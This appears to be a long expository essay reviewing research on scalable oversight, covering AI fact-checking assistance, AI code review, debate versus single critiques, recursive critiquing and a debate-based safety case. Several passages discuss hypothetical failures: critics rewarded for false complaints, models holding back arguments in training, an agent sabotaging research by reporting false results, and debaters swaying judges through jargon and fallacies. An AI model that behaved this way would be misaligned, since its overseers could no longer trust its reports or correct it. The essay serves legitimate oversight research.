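If people have less time for each decision, it matters more whether an assistant improves their judgement or replaces it. Jain and colleagues measured this in their fact-checking study of 1,918 sentences. An AI rater searched the web and judged each sentence 50 times. Its answer was the most common verdict, and its confidence was the share of valid attempts that gave it. The AI rater was right 87.7% of the time, compared with 80.6% for the majority vote of several unaided people.

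The researchers then accepted the AI's verdict when its confidence was above 62% and asked people about the other 280 sentences. The gain from such a division of labour is

share of cases given to people × (people's accuracy − AI's accuracy on those cases)

People gave the right verdict on 71.3% of the 280 sentences and the AI on 60.5%, which raised overall accuracy by 0.146 × 10.8, or about 1.6 percentage points, to 89.3%. When people could also see the AI's search results and the quotations it had selected, their majority vote was right on 84.5% of the sentences and overall accuracy rose to 91.3%. Some of that gain may be due to practice, because the assisted ratings came later and people from earlier rounds could take part again.

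A fairer test of the assistant compared groups of raters who worked at around the same time. Individual raters who saw the search results and quotations judged 73.3% of the difficult sentences correctly, compared with 69.3% for those without help. Most of the gain came from sentences the AI had judged correctly, where accuracy rose from 71.3% to 79.3%. Raters who also saw the AI's reasoning and verdict reached 86% on those sentences, but they relied on the AI too much when it was wrong, which roughly cancelled out the benefit. The quotations stopped making a significant difference once practice had raised unaided accuracy on the full set from 75.1% to 82.7%.

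One group of raters saw two complete arguments from the AI, one for and one against the sentence, as in a debate with one simultaneous turn. This prevented over-reliance but did not improve accuracy. The researchers suggest that raters may have ignored both arguments.

In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026) tried to extend the result beyond fact-checking. The project had the same lead researcher as the earlier study and used nine datasets, including science questions, long stories, and conversations in which an AI might be deceiving someone. On the eight datasets used to test combined ratings, GPT-5-mini alone scored 68.9%, and the best combination with unaided people scored 69.3%. The study was far too small to distinguish this difference from chance.

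The formula helps explain the result. People were right and the AI wrong on only 8.9% of items, so choosing perfectly between them could have added at most 8.9 percentage points to the AI's accuracy. The AI's confidence also poorly predicted which items those were, and on the deception tests it did no better than chance.

Xu and colleagues then showed people the AI's two most likely answers, with explanations, for the questions on which it was least confident. Human accuracy rose from 28.4% to 38.3%, slightly above the AI's 37.7%. Most of the gain came from questions the AI had answered correctly, where people improved by 17.4 points. Where it was wrong, they improved by 5.3 points, which was not statistically significant. The help therefore brought people up to the AI's level without making them much better at correcting it, even though an overseer is needed most when the AI is wrong.

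The participants were members of the public, so the result may not apply to a programmer reviewing familiar code. Still, both studies suggest that a code reviewer should give people something to test, such as a script that tries to open "/safedir_old/salaries.txt", and not just say that `startswith` is insecure.

Trębacz said that programmers at OpenAI were starting to treat the reviewer's approval as a sign that code was safe. The company also reported that fewer merged changes later needed bug fixes, but it gave no figures and did not separate the reviewer's effect from that of other factors.

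### Does a product reviewer still count as oversight?

Trębacz presents code review as scalable oversight in practice, because people's ability to check code has to grow as fast as AI's ability to write it. There is a good case for this, since a model identifies a specific flaw in another model's work, and a person who can run the code verifies the flaw and decides whether to merge the change. The reviewer also fits into a routine that programmers already follow, and a stricter critic would provide less oversight if everyone switched it off.

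The theory of debate assumes a critic that never misses a flaw, whereas OpenAI's code reviewer is designed to leave out possible flaws it is unsure about. A review with no comments is therefore weak evidence that the code is sound. The judge in a debate is also supposed to decide which side is right, while a programmer who receives a review comment usually wants to finish the job.

If the reviewer warns that the "/safedir" function would open files in "/safedir_old", a programmer who knows that no such folder exists on the company's server may reasonably dismiss the comment, but somebody could create the folder later. If OpenAI rewarded the reviewer for accepted comments, the reviewer would learn to stop giving this warning. Trębacz and colleagues measure the reviewer's success by accepted comments, though they do not say that they train it this way. Trębacz suggested that deployment data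 could provide training signals for recursive reward modeling, but she also warned that relying on such data could favour what is easy to measure over the worst possible failures.

Debate relies on self-play, so using the same model to write and review code is consistent with it. But Trębacz and colleagues describe no contest in which Codex's reviewer is rewarded for exposing the writer's errors.

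Recursive reward modeling describes these products better than debate does, because a person can still reject code in which the reviewer found nothing wrong. That safeguard depends on somebody reading the code. Late in the period that He and colleagues studied, the company began accepting some pull requests with AI review and automatic approval, so no person judged either the code or the critique.

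## One critique compared with a full debate, 2024 to 2026

CriticGPT and OpenAI's code reviewer leave out the replies and counter-replies of a full debate. Each extra turn takes computation and the judge's time, but it could make individual verdicts more accurate. It could also change what critics learn in training, because an opponent would reply to false complaints. Researchers have tested the first effect much more than the second.

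Language models began to replace people as debaters in several studies from 2024. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues had models argue about stories that the judge could not read. In *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, Kenton, Siegel and colleagues added mathematics, code, logic and images. Both studies compared debate with consultancy, in which a single model argues for one answer, right or wrong, without an opponent. Debate helped when the story was hidden, but the gains were smaller or absent when the judge could see the whole problem. Arnesen, Rein and Michael found that training debaters by self-play made judges more accurate. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) reviewed this work and concluded that debate had helped mainly when debaters knew more than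 the judge. Consultancy is also easy to beat if the consultant often has to defend a wrong answer unopposed. Beating it suggests that having an opponent helps, but not that the opponent needs more than one turn.

### Taking the rebuttals away

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) tested rebuttals directly. One model, the proposer, answers a question. A copy of the proposer acts as the critic and can agree or disagree with the answer. Both then make two rounds of speeches, writing at the same time in each round. A weaker model from the same family reads everything and decides whether the answer is right.

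The team used 976 competitive-programming problems from CodeContests+ and 120 puzzles from ARC-AGI-2, an abstract-reasoning test in which the solver must produce an exact grid of colours. The judge always saw the problem and the answer. The debaters were far more capable than the judges on the puzzles. Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 62.5% by itself, while its judge, Gemini 3 Flash, solved 12.5%. The differences were smaller on code, such as 73.7% against 65.2% for the largest pair of Qwen models.

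Each judge worked under four conditions: the answer alone, the answer with the proposer's defence of it (consultancy), the answer with the critic's first message, and the full debate. This version of consultancy is harder to beat than the earlier one because the consultant defends an answer it chose itself.

The researchers scored verdicts by macro-F1. For right answers and wrong answers separately, they calculated

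F1 = 2 × hits / (2 × hits + false alarms + misses)

and then averaged the two results. For wrong answers, a hit is a wrong answer that the judge rejects, a false alarm is a right answer that it rejects, and a miss is a wrong answer that it accepts. If 75% of answers are right, a judge that accepts everything has an accuracy of 75% but a macro-F1 of only 0.43, because its F1 for wrong answers is zero.

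| Debaters / judge | Task | Answer alone | Consultancy | One critique | Full debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B / Qwen3.5-35B | Code | 0.661 | 0.692 | 0.846 | 0.833 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro / Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | 0.719 | 0.766 | 0.896 | 0.906 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 / Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | 0.621 | 0.615 | 0.761 | 0.773 |
| gpt-oss-120B / gpt-oss-20B | Code | 0.789 | 0.777 | 0.773 | 0.791 |
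| Qwen3.5-35B / Qwen3-4B | Code | 0.729 | 0.741 | 0.752 | 0.739 |

In the first three pairs, debate beat consultancy by 14 to 16 points. One critique did as well as the full debate, with a difference of at most 1.3 points that could easily be chance, and the judge gave the same verdict with both methods in 94% to 99% of cases. In the last two pairs neither method helped, though gains smaller than about 3 to 5 points remain possible.

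Where debate helped, it mostly stopped judges from accepting wrong answers. Judges accepted wrong answers 7.3 to 10 percentage points less often than they did with consultancy, and rejected right answers about as often. If the verdicts were used as rewards, accepting a wrong answer would do more harm than rejecting a right one, because it would teach a model to repeat the error.

*When does debate help a weak judge?*, an informal account of the same experiments by Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, describes a typical success. A program had to build a tree (a branching network) of n points whose subtree sizes added up to s. The program refused only if s was below n, although the sum is always at least 2n − 1. Without a critic, the judge worked through the sample inputs and accepted the program. When the critic pointed out the true minimum, the judge tried n = 3 and s = 3, saw that the sum would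 have to be at least 5, and rejected the program.

In a failure from the gpt-oss pair, the critic correctly flagged a program's wrong output for n = 0. The judge wrote out a table of checks that wrongly showed the code as having a special rule for n = 0, and dismissed the critic's objection with high confidence.

### When a critique is worth reading

Two conditions separated the successes from the failures. The critic had to be better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judge had to check what the critic wrote. The debaters in all five pairs were better at checking answers than at producing them, so that alone was not enough.

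To see whether judges checked anything, the researchers reviewed transcripts with correct verdicts. The gpt-oss judge worked something out for itself in 67–82% of them when it had no critic, but in only 16–31% when it had one. In the three successful pairs, the rate was at least 78% in every condition.

However, the successful judges' scores were within three points of the critic's. If a judge merely repeats the critic's verdict, developers might as well use that verdict directly. In a later analysis of the code problems, the larger Qwen judge had a recall of 0.875 when the critic was right and 0.466 when it was wrong. Critics probably make more mistakes on harder problems, which would explain some of the drop, but the researchers suspected that the judges were largely accepting the critic's verdicts without really checking them.

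The gain also depends on how weak the judge is. When Elasky and colleagues replaced the larger Qwen judge with a model as capable as the debaters, the judge's score from the answer alone rose from 0.661 to 0.801. The score with one critique barely changed, from 0.846 to 0.847, so the benefit of the critique fell from 18.5 points to 4.6. This is moderately good news for scalable oversight, where judges are weaker than the models they assess.

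Some of the original gain came from a poor prompt, which told judges to be sceptical and made the Qwen judge reject too many right answers when it had no critic. With a simpler prompt, debate's lead over consultancy on this pair fell from 14.0 points to 7.3, which was still statistically significant. Giving the judge two independent consultants instead of one did not close the gap, so the critic's benefit on code does not seem to come from extra computation alone.

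### Why the rebuttals changed so little

One explanation is that the critics seldom invented objections, especially on the puzzles. Most of their errors were approvals of wrong answers. A rebuttal can expose an invented flaw, but a proposer has no reason to point out a real flaw that the critic missed.

The models were also untrained in this game, so critics had not learned to write persuasive false objections, nor proposers to answer them. Elasky and colleagues therefore limit their conclusion to verdicts at test time and say that later speeches could still be useful in training.

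A theoretical result explains why one objection can be enough in some cases. Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *Debate is efficient with your time*, study how much of a debate the judge has to read. Suppose Alice claims to know the output of a circuit, a computation made up of simple logical steps called gates, and writes down the value of every gate. Bob points to one gate whose value does not follow from its inputs. For a circuit with m gates, the judge needs to read at most

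log₂ m + 3 bits

The logarithm is the number of bits Bob needs to identify a gate, and the other three bits are that gate's claimed output and its two inputs. With about a million gates, the judge reads only 23 bits. Alice does not need to reply, because the judge can see whether the gate is right.

The proof assumes debaters with unlimited ability, so Bob always finds the faulty gate. Alice also has to write out the entire computation, which is impossible for the hardest problems that debate can decide in theory. Those problems still need many turns, although the judge can skip most of what the debaters write. A program that fails on a particular input is close to the simple case, but a research plan is not, because people can disagree about whether any one step follows from the others.

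### Two objections from a reader

One reader objected that macro-F1 might exaggerate the benefit of debate, since it gives higher scores to judges who accept and reject answers in similar numbers. If half the answers are right and a judge guesses at random, its accuracy is 50% however many it accepts, but its macro-F1 falls from 0.50 if it accepts half of them to about 0.40 if it accepts 90%. Consultancy tends to make judges accept more answers, so it could score lower than debate even if it gave the judge no less information.

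The researchers accepted this criticism and recalculated their results. Debate still helped, though the size of the benefit depended on the measure. For the larger Qwen pair on code, random judges with the same acceptance rates would have differed by only about one point. The researchers also compared balanced accuracy, the average of a judge's accuracy on right answers and on wrong answers, which is 50% for any judge that guesses. Debate raised balanced accuracy by 13 to 14 points in the three successful pairs. The gain in ordinary accuracy was smaller, at 7.6 points on code and about 11 on the puzzles.

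The measured benefit of debate also depends on the baseline. The researchers later added more than 700 mathematics problems, on which the gpt-oss judge scored 0.750 from the answer alone, 0.682 with consultancy and 0.746 with debate. Debate beat consultancy only because consultancy's one-sided defence had made the judge's verdicts worse. For a critic, the score from the answer alone is usually the fairer comparison, since a real judge doesn't need to read a defence first.

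The same reader objected that the set-up was not adversarial. The critic was free to agree and could be seen as part of a more elaborate grader, whereas scalable oversight needs tests in which a model tries to mislead the judge. The researchers agreed that their version was collaborative. They plan to train models both in a zero-sum game and in a game where the two models compete only if they disagree. If the models agree, neither gets a reward, and both lose reward if they are wrong.

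This objection weakens the finding about rebuttals more than the one about F1. Rebuttals added little in the experiment, but the critic was fairly honest, so the result may not hold for critics that training has rewarded for winning.

### Criticising the critique

A judge could also get help from a second critic who assesses the first. Wen, Lou and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Oversight for Superhuman AI via Recursive Self-Critiquing*, tested whether this is easier than criticising the answer, and whether a third level is easier still. (This is a different team from the one that studied misleading programs in 2024.)

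They use "critique" to mean more than a statement of a flaw. A critic reads two answers to a multiple-choice question, compares their reasoning and gives its own answer. At the next level, a critic reads the same two answers and two critiques of them, then answers the question again. Unlike a debate judge, a critic at any level can reject everything it has read.

The researchers began with people in every role. They recruited 32 graduates, most of whom had worked full-time as data annotators, and used 64 questions from each of five Chinese exams or exam sections. Accuracy rose at each level, from 66.3% to 82.5% to 90.6% in mathematics, for example. But someone critiquing critiques benefits from four earlier pieces of work. To account for this, the team counted each answer or critique as one unit of effort, so a critique of critiques counted as five, and compared it with majority votes that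 took about the same effort.

| Exam | One answer | Vote among answers | Vote among critiques | Critique of critiques |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English reading | 49.1% | 55.8% | 60.8% | 60.9% |
| Mathematics | 66.3% | 81.8% | 86.6% | 90.6% |
| Chinese reading | 71.6% | 79.7% | 84.4% | 84.4% |
| Visual puzzles | 65.0% | 78.1% | 77.1% | 79.7% |
| Civil service reasoning | 69.7% | 83.6% | 84.9% | 85.9% |

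At equal effort, most of the advantage disappears. The second level leads a vote among critiques by 0 to 4 points, and with 64 questions, 4 points is fewer than three questions. A third level, which the team tried on two exams, beat the best vote at a lower level by about 4 points in English and less than 3 in mathematics. These results all point in the same direction, but they are weak evidence that criticising a critique is easier than writing one, and better evidence that comparing answers is more useful than collecting more of them.

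People then took the top position above AI-written material, using questions on which Qwen models did better than they did. The accuracy of human judges changed as follows when they also saw the models' critiques, and then the models' critiques of those critiques:

| Exam and model | AI answers only | With AI critiques | With critiques of critiques |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, Qwen2.5-7B | 53.1% | 56.3% | 54.7% |
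| Mathematics, Qwen2.5-72B | 68.8% | 70.3% | 65.6% |
| English, Qwen2.5-7B | 59.4% | 67.2% | 64.1% |
| English, Qwen2.5-72B | 67.2% | 64.1% | 71.9% |

Adding a first layer of critiques helped in three of the four cases, but adding a second layer hurt in three. Wen and colleagues emphasise that people were usually more accurate than the AI at the level below. That is encouraging for human oversight, but it was already true of people who read two AI answers and chose between them. The results in the table give little reason to add a critique of the critiques.

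Models did worse than people in these roles. In most tests, neither critiques nor higher-level critiques improved much on the models' first answers. When Qwen2.5-14B received one right and one wrong answer, it gave the right answer 55.5% of the time, but when both were wrong, it did so only 1.1% of the time. These were small models without special training as critics, so the results are weak evidence about current systems. They show, however, that adding another level cannot help much if the critic only picks from the answers below it.

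### Right verdicts for the wrong reasons

All these experiments score the judge's final answer. A judge who rejects a faulty program because of a hallucinated bug is therefore scored as correct, although nobody could repair the program from that critique. Researchers need solutions in which experts have already marked the real flaw to test whether debates and critiques expose it.

*FindTheFlaws* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2026) provides five datasets of this kind, covering medicine, mathematics, science, programming and specialist topics that include surgery, US law and the invented language Lojban. Each has long solutions that experts have either approved or annotated with specific errors. The team asked several models, the newest being OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, to judge the solutions and explain their verdicts. Another model then checked whether each explanation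 matched the expert's.

The best model's explanation matched the experts' annotations in 80% of flawed medical solutions and 69% of flawed science solutions. On the science questions, GPT-4o judged solutions about as well as Claude Opus 4 and o3-mini, but was worse at identifying the error. This resembles the discriminator-critique gap, except that critiques are checked against experts' annotations instead of a judge's opinion of whether they are helpful.

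The programming data most closely match the situation of someone reading a critique. Each item contains a program and an argument about whether the program is correct, and the model has to assess the argument. The best model could almost always tell whether the argument reached the right conclusion, with an F1 of 0.97. But when an argument reached the right conclusion by faulty reasoning, the best model identified the fault only about 40% of the time, compared with 26% for human programmers. (The confidence interval printed for the 40% does not contain it, so one of the figures must be a misprint.) Experts often disagreed about what was wrong with these arguments, which lowers the highest score anyone could reach.

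For the "/safedir" function, such an argument might correctly say that the code is insecure but give the false reason that it does not resolve "..". A judge who only has to accept or reject the function would still reach the right verdict by believing it, but a programmer would fix the wrong thing. If the critic's reward depended only on the judge's verdict, training would also reinforce the false reason.

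*FindTheFlaws* provides test material but does not compare critiques with debates. By 2025, models matched or beat the human baselines on most of it, so it is now most useful for experiments with a deliberately weak judge. Its flaws may also differ from those a model would produce if training had rewarded it for misleading people.

### Style against substance

A judge may also be swayed by how an argument sounds. *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues, October 2026) reported an experiment in which 369 people each read a six-turn debate between language models. The debate was about which of two suspects had committed the crime in a detective story that the participants had not read.

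In most of the debates, the researchers had rewritten one side's arguments to exploit a known weakness in human judgement. Some versions were longer, some used professional-sounding jargon, some relied on a logical fallacy, and some tried to make the reader's first impression stick. The rewritten side accused the real culprit in half of these debates and an innocent suspect in the other half.

The rewriting moved verdicts towards that side by 8.6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 2.9 to 14.2). The estimates for the four techniques ranged from 7.1 to 11.1 points, but none was individually statistically significant. The team had kept only rewritten debates that swayed at least one of six AI judges in the intended direction and none in the other, so the result applies to manipulation chosen because it seemed to work. We can't infer from it how often trained debaters would learn these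 techniques.

People correctly identified the culprit 63% of the time when the truthful side spoke first and 41% when it spoke second. The average is about 52%, barely better than chance. But each of the four stories always used the same speaking order, so some of the difference may be due to the stories.

The study is less damaging to debate than its title suggests, because the researchers rewrote one side's turns and left the other side's unchanged. The opponent could not point out a fallacy or translate the jargon in the new version, which a real debate would allow and which might help. The 88 participants who correctly identified the manipulated side chose it 48% of the time, compared with 63% for other participants. This does not prove that a warning would work, because people who were harder to persuade may have been better at noticing manipulation.

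Liu and colleagues' finding probably also applies to a single critique, although they did not test one. Like a debater, a critic can use jargon, pad its complaints or reason badly, and its reader sees no opposing argument. If the order effect is real, it would also favour the claim a reader sees first, and some reviewers read the critique before they have formed a view of the code.

Unlike the participants, who could not consult the evidence directly, the reader of a critique can sometimes test its claims. Someone who creates the file in "/safedir_old" and sees it open can judge the warning by that result rather than by its wording. In the detective study, people whose explanations focused on physical evidence were right 77% of the time, compared with 46% for the rest. Many complaints about a summary or a research plan offer nothing to test, which leaves the reader in much the same position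 as the participants.

### A reply as a deterrent

The best case for a full debate concerns training. If a critic earns reward whenever it convinces the judge, a false complaint can pay as well as a true one. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a critic gains 1 point when the judge believes a complaint and loses 0.2 when the judge rejects it. If the judge believes 40% of false complaints, each earns on average

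0.4 × 1 − 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.28

Training will then encourage false complaints about sound answers. If a good rebuttal reduces the share that the judge believes to 10%, the average becomes

0.1 × 1 − 0.9 × 0.2 = −0.08

and the critic does better to stay silent. Once it has learned this, rebuttals will have few false complaints to correct and will change few verdicts. Removing them at test time might then make no difference, even though the critic would have turned out worse without them. The 2026 experiment with rebuttals cannot rule this out.

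The argument works only if true rebuttals persuade judges more than false ones. An author can also use its reply to talk the judge out of a valid criticism, and the consultancy results show that a one-sided defence can make a judge accept more wrong answers. No study described here has trained critics with and without rebuttals and compared how often each kind misleads a judge.

Buhl and colleagues, most of whom work at the UK's AI Security Institute, set out what debate training would have to achieve before a developer could rely on it. They do this by sketching a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe for a particular use. In their example, an AI company uses an agent to do research that would take a person 5 to 15 days, and the danger is that it sabotages the work, for instance by reporting false results. The argument rests on four claims:

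1. Training has brought the models close to an equilibrium of the debate game.
2. At that equilibrium, the agent gives wrong answers in no more than a small share of cases.
3. That share stays small while the agent is in use, because debates about its real work continue to train it.
4. A small share of errors cannot cause a disaster in this setting.

The last claim holds only if the harm the agent can do before its next update is small compared with what is at stake. If a single decision can do at most ρ harm, and the agent makes k decisions between updates, it can do roughly ρ × k harm before training can correct it.

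Several of the things these claims need are also missing when a critic works alone:

| Requirement | Debate training | A lone critic |
|---|---|---|
| The best strategy is to be honest | Proofs exist for idealised debaters | No comparable proof for a critic that people reward for seeming helpful |
| Models do not hold back strong arguments during training | Nobody knows how to guarantee this | The same problem, since a critic could keep quiet about a flaw |
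| Obfuscated arguments do not win | A newer form of debate may prevent them | No protection when the critic cannot locate the flaw |
| Judges make few systematic errors | Needs much more evidence | The same, with nobody to correct a misleading critique |
| Small errors in probabilities do not change the result | The newer form of debate needs this to give useful answers | Does not arise in this form |
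| Answers stay honest in use | Further debates keep training the agent | Requires the critic's findings to train the model that writes the answers |

In prover-estimator debate, the newer form, one model breaks its argument into smaller claims and the other estimates how likely each is to be true. The rewards are meant to stop an argument from winning if it has a flaw that neither model can find. The method gives no answer when tiny changes in those estimates would alter the result.

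The problem in the second row particularly affects critics. Buhl and colleagues worry that a model might deliberately avoid a strong counterargument in training so that it never learns to use that argument. A developer would see only a critic that found nothing wrong. They suggest, among other things, training the critic further while the other model stays fixed and checking whether the critic starts to win more often, but they consider the problem unsolved. They also say that nobody could make a strong safety argument from their sketch with current techniques.

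A critic can work without an opponent when something else checks its criticisms, such as the planted bugs in CriticGPT's training, the validator in *RLAC* or DeepSeek's meta-verifier. Each of these checks relies on a known flaw, a test or expert labels. Research that takes a person two weeks often has none of these, and the safety case was written for that kind of work.
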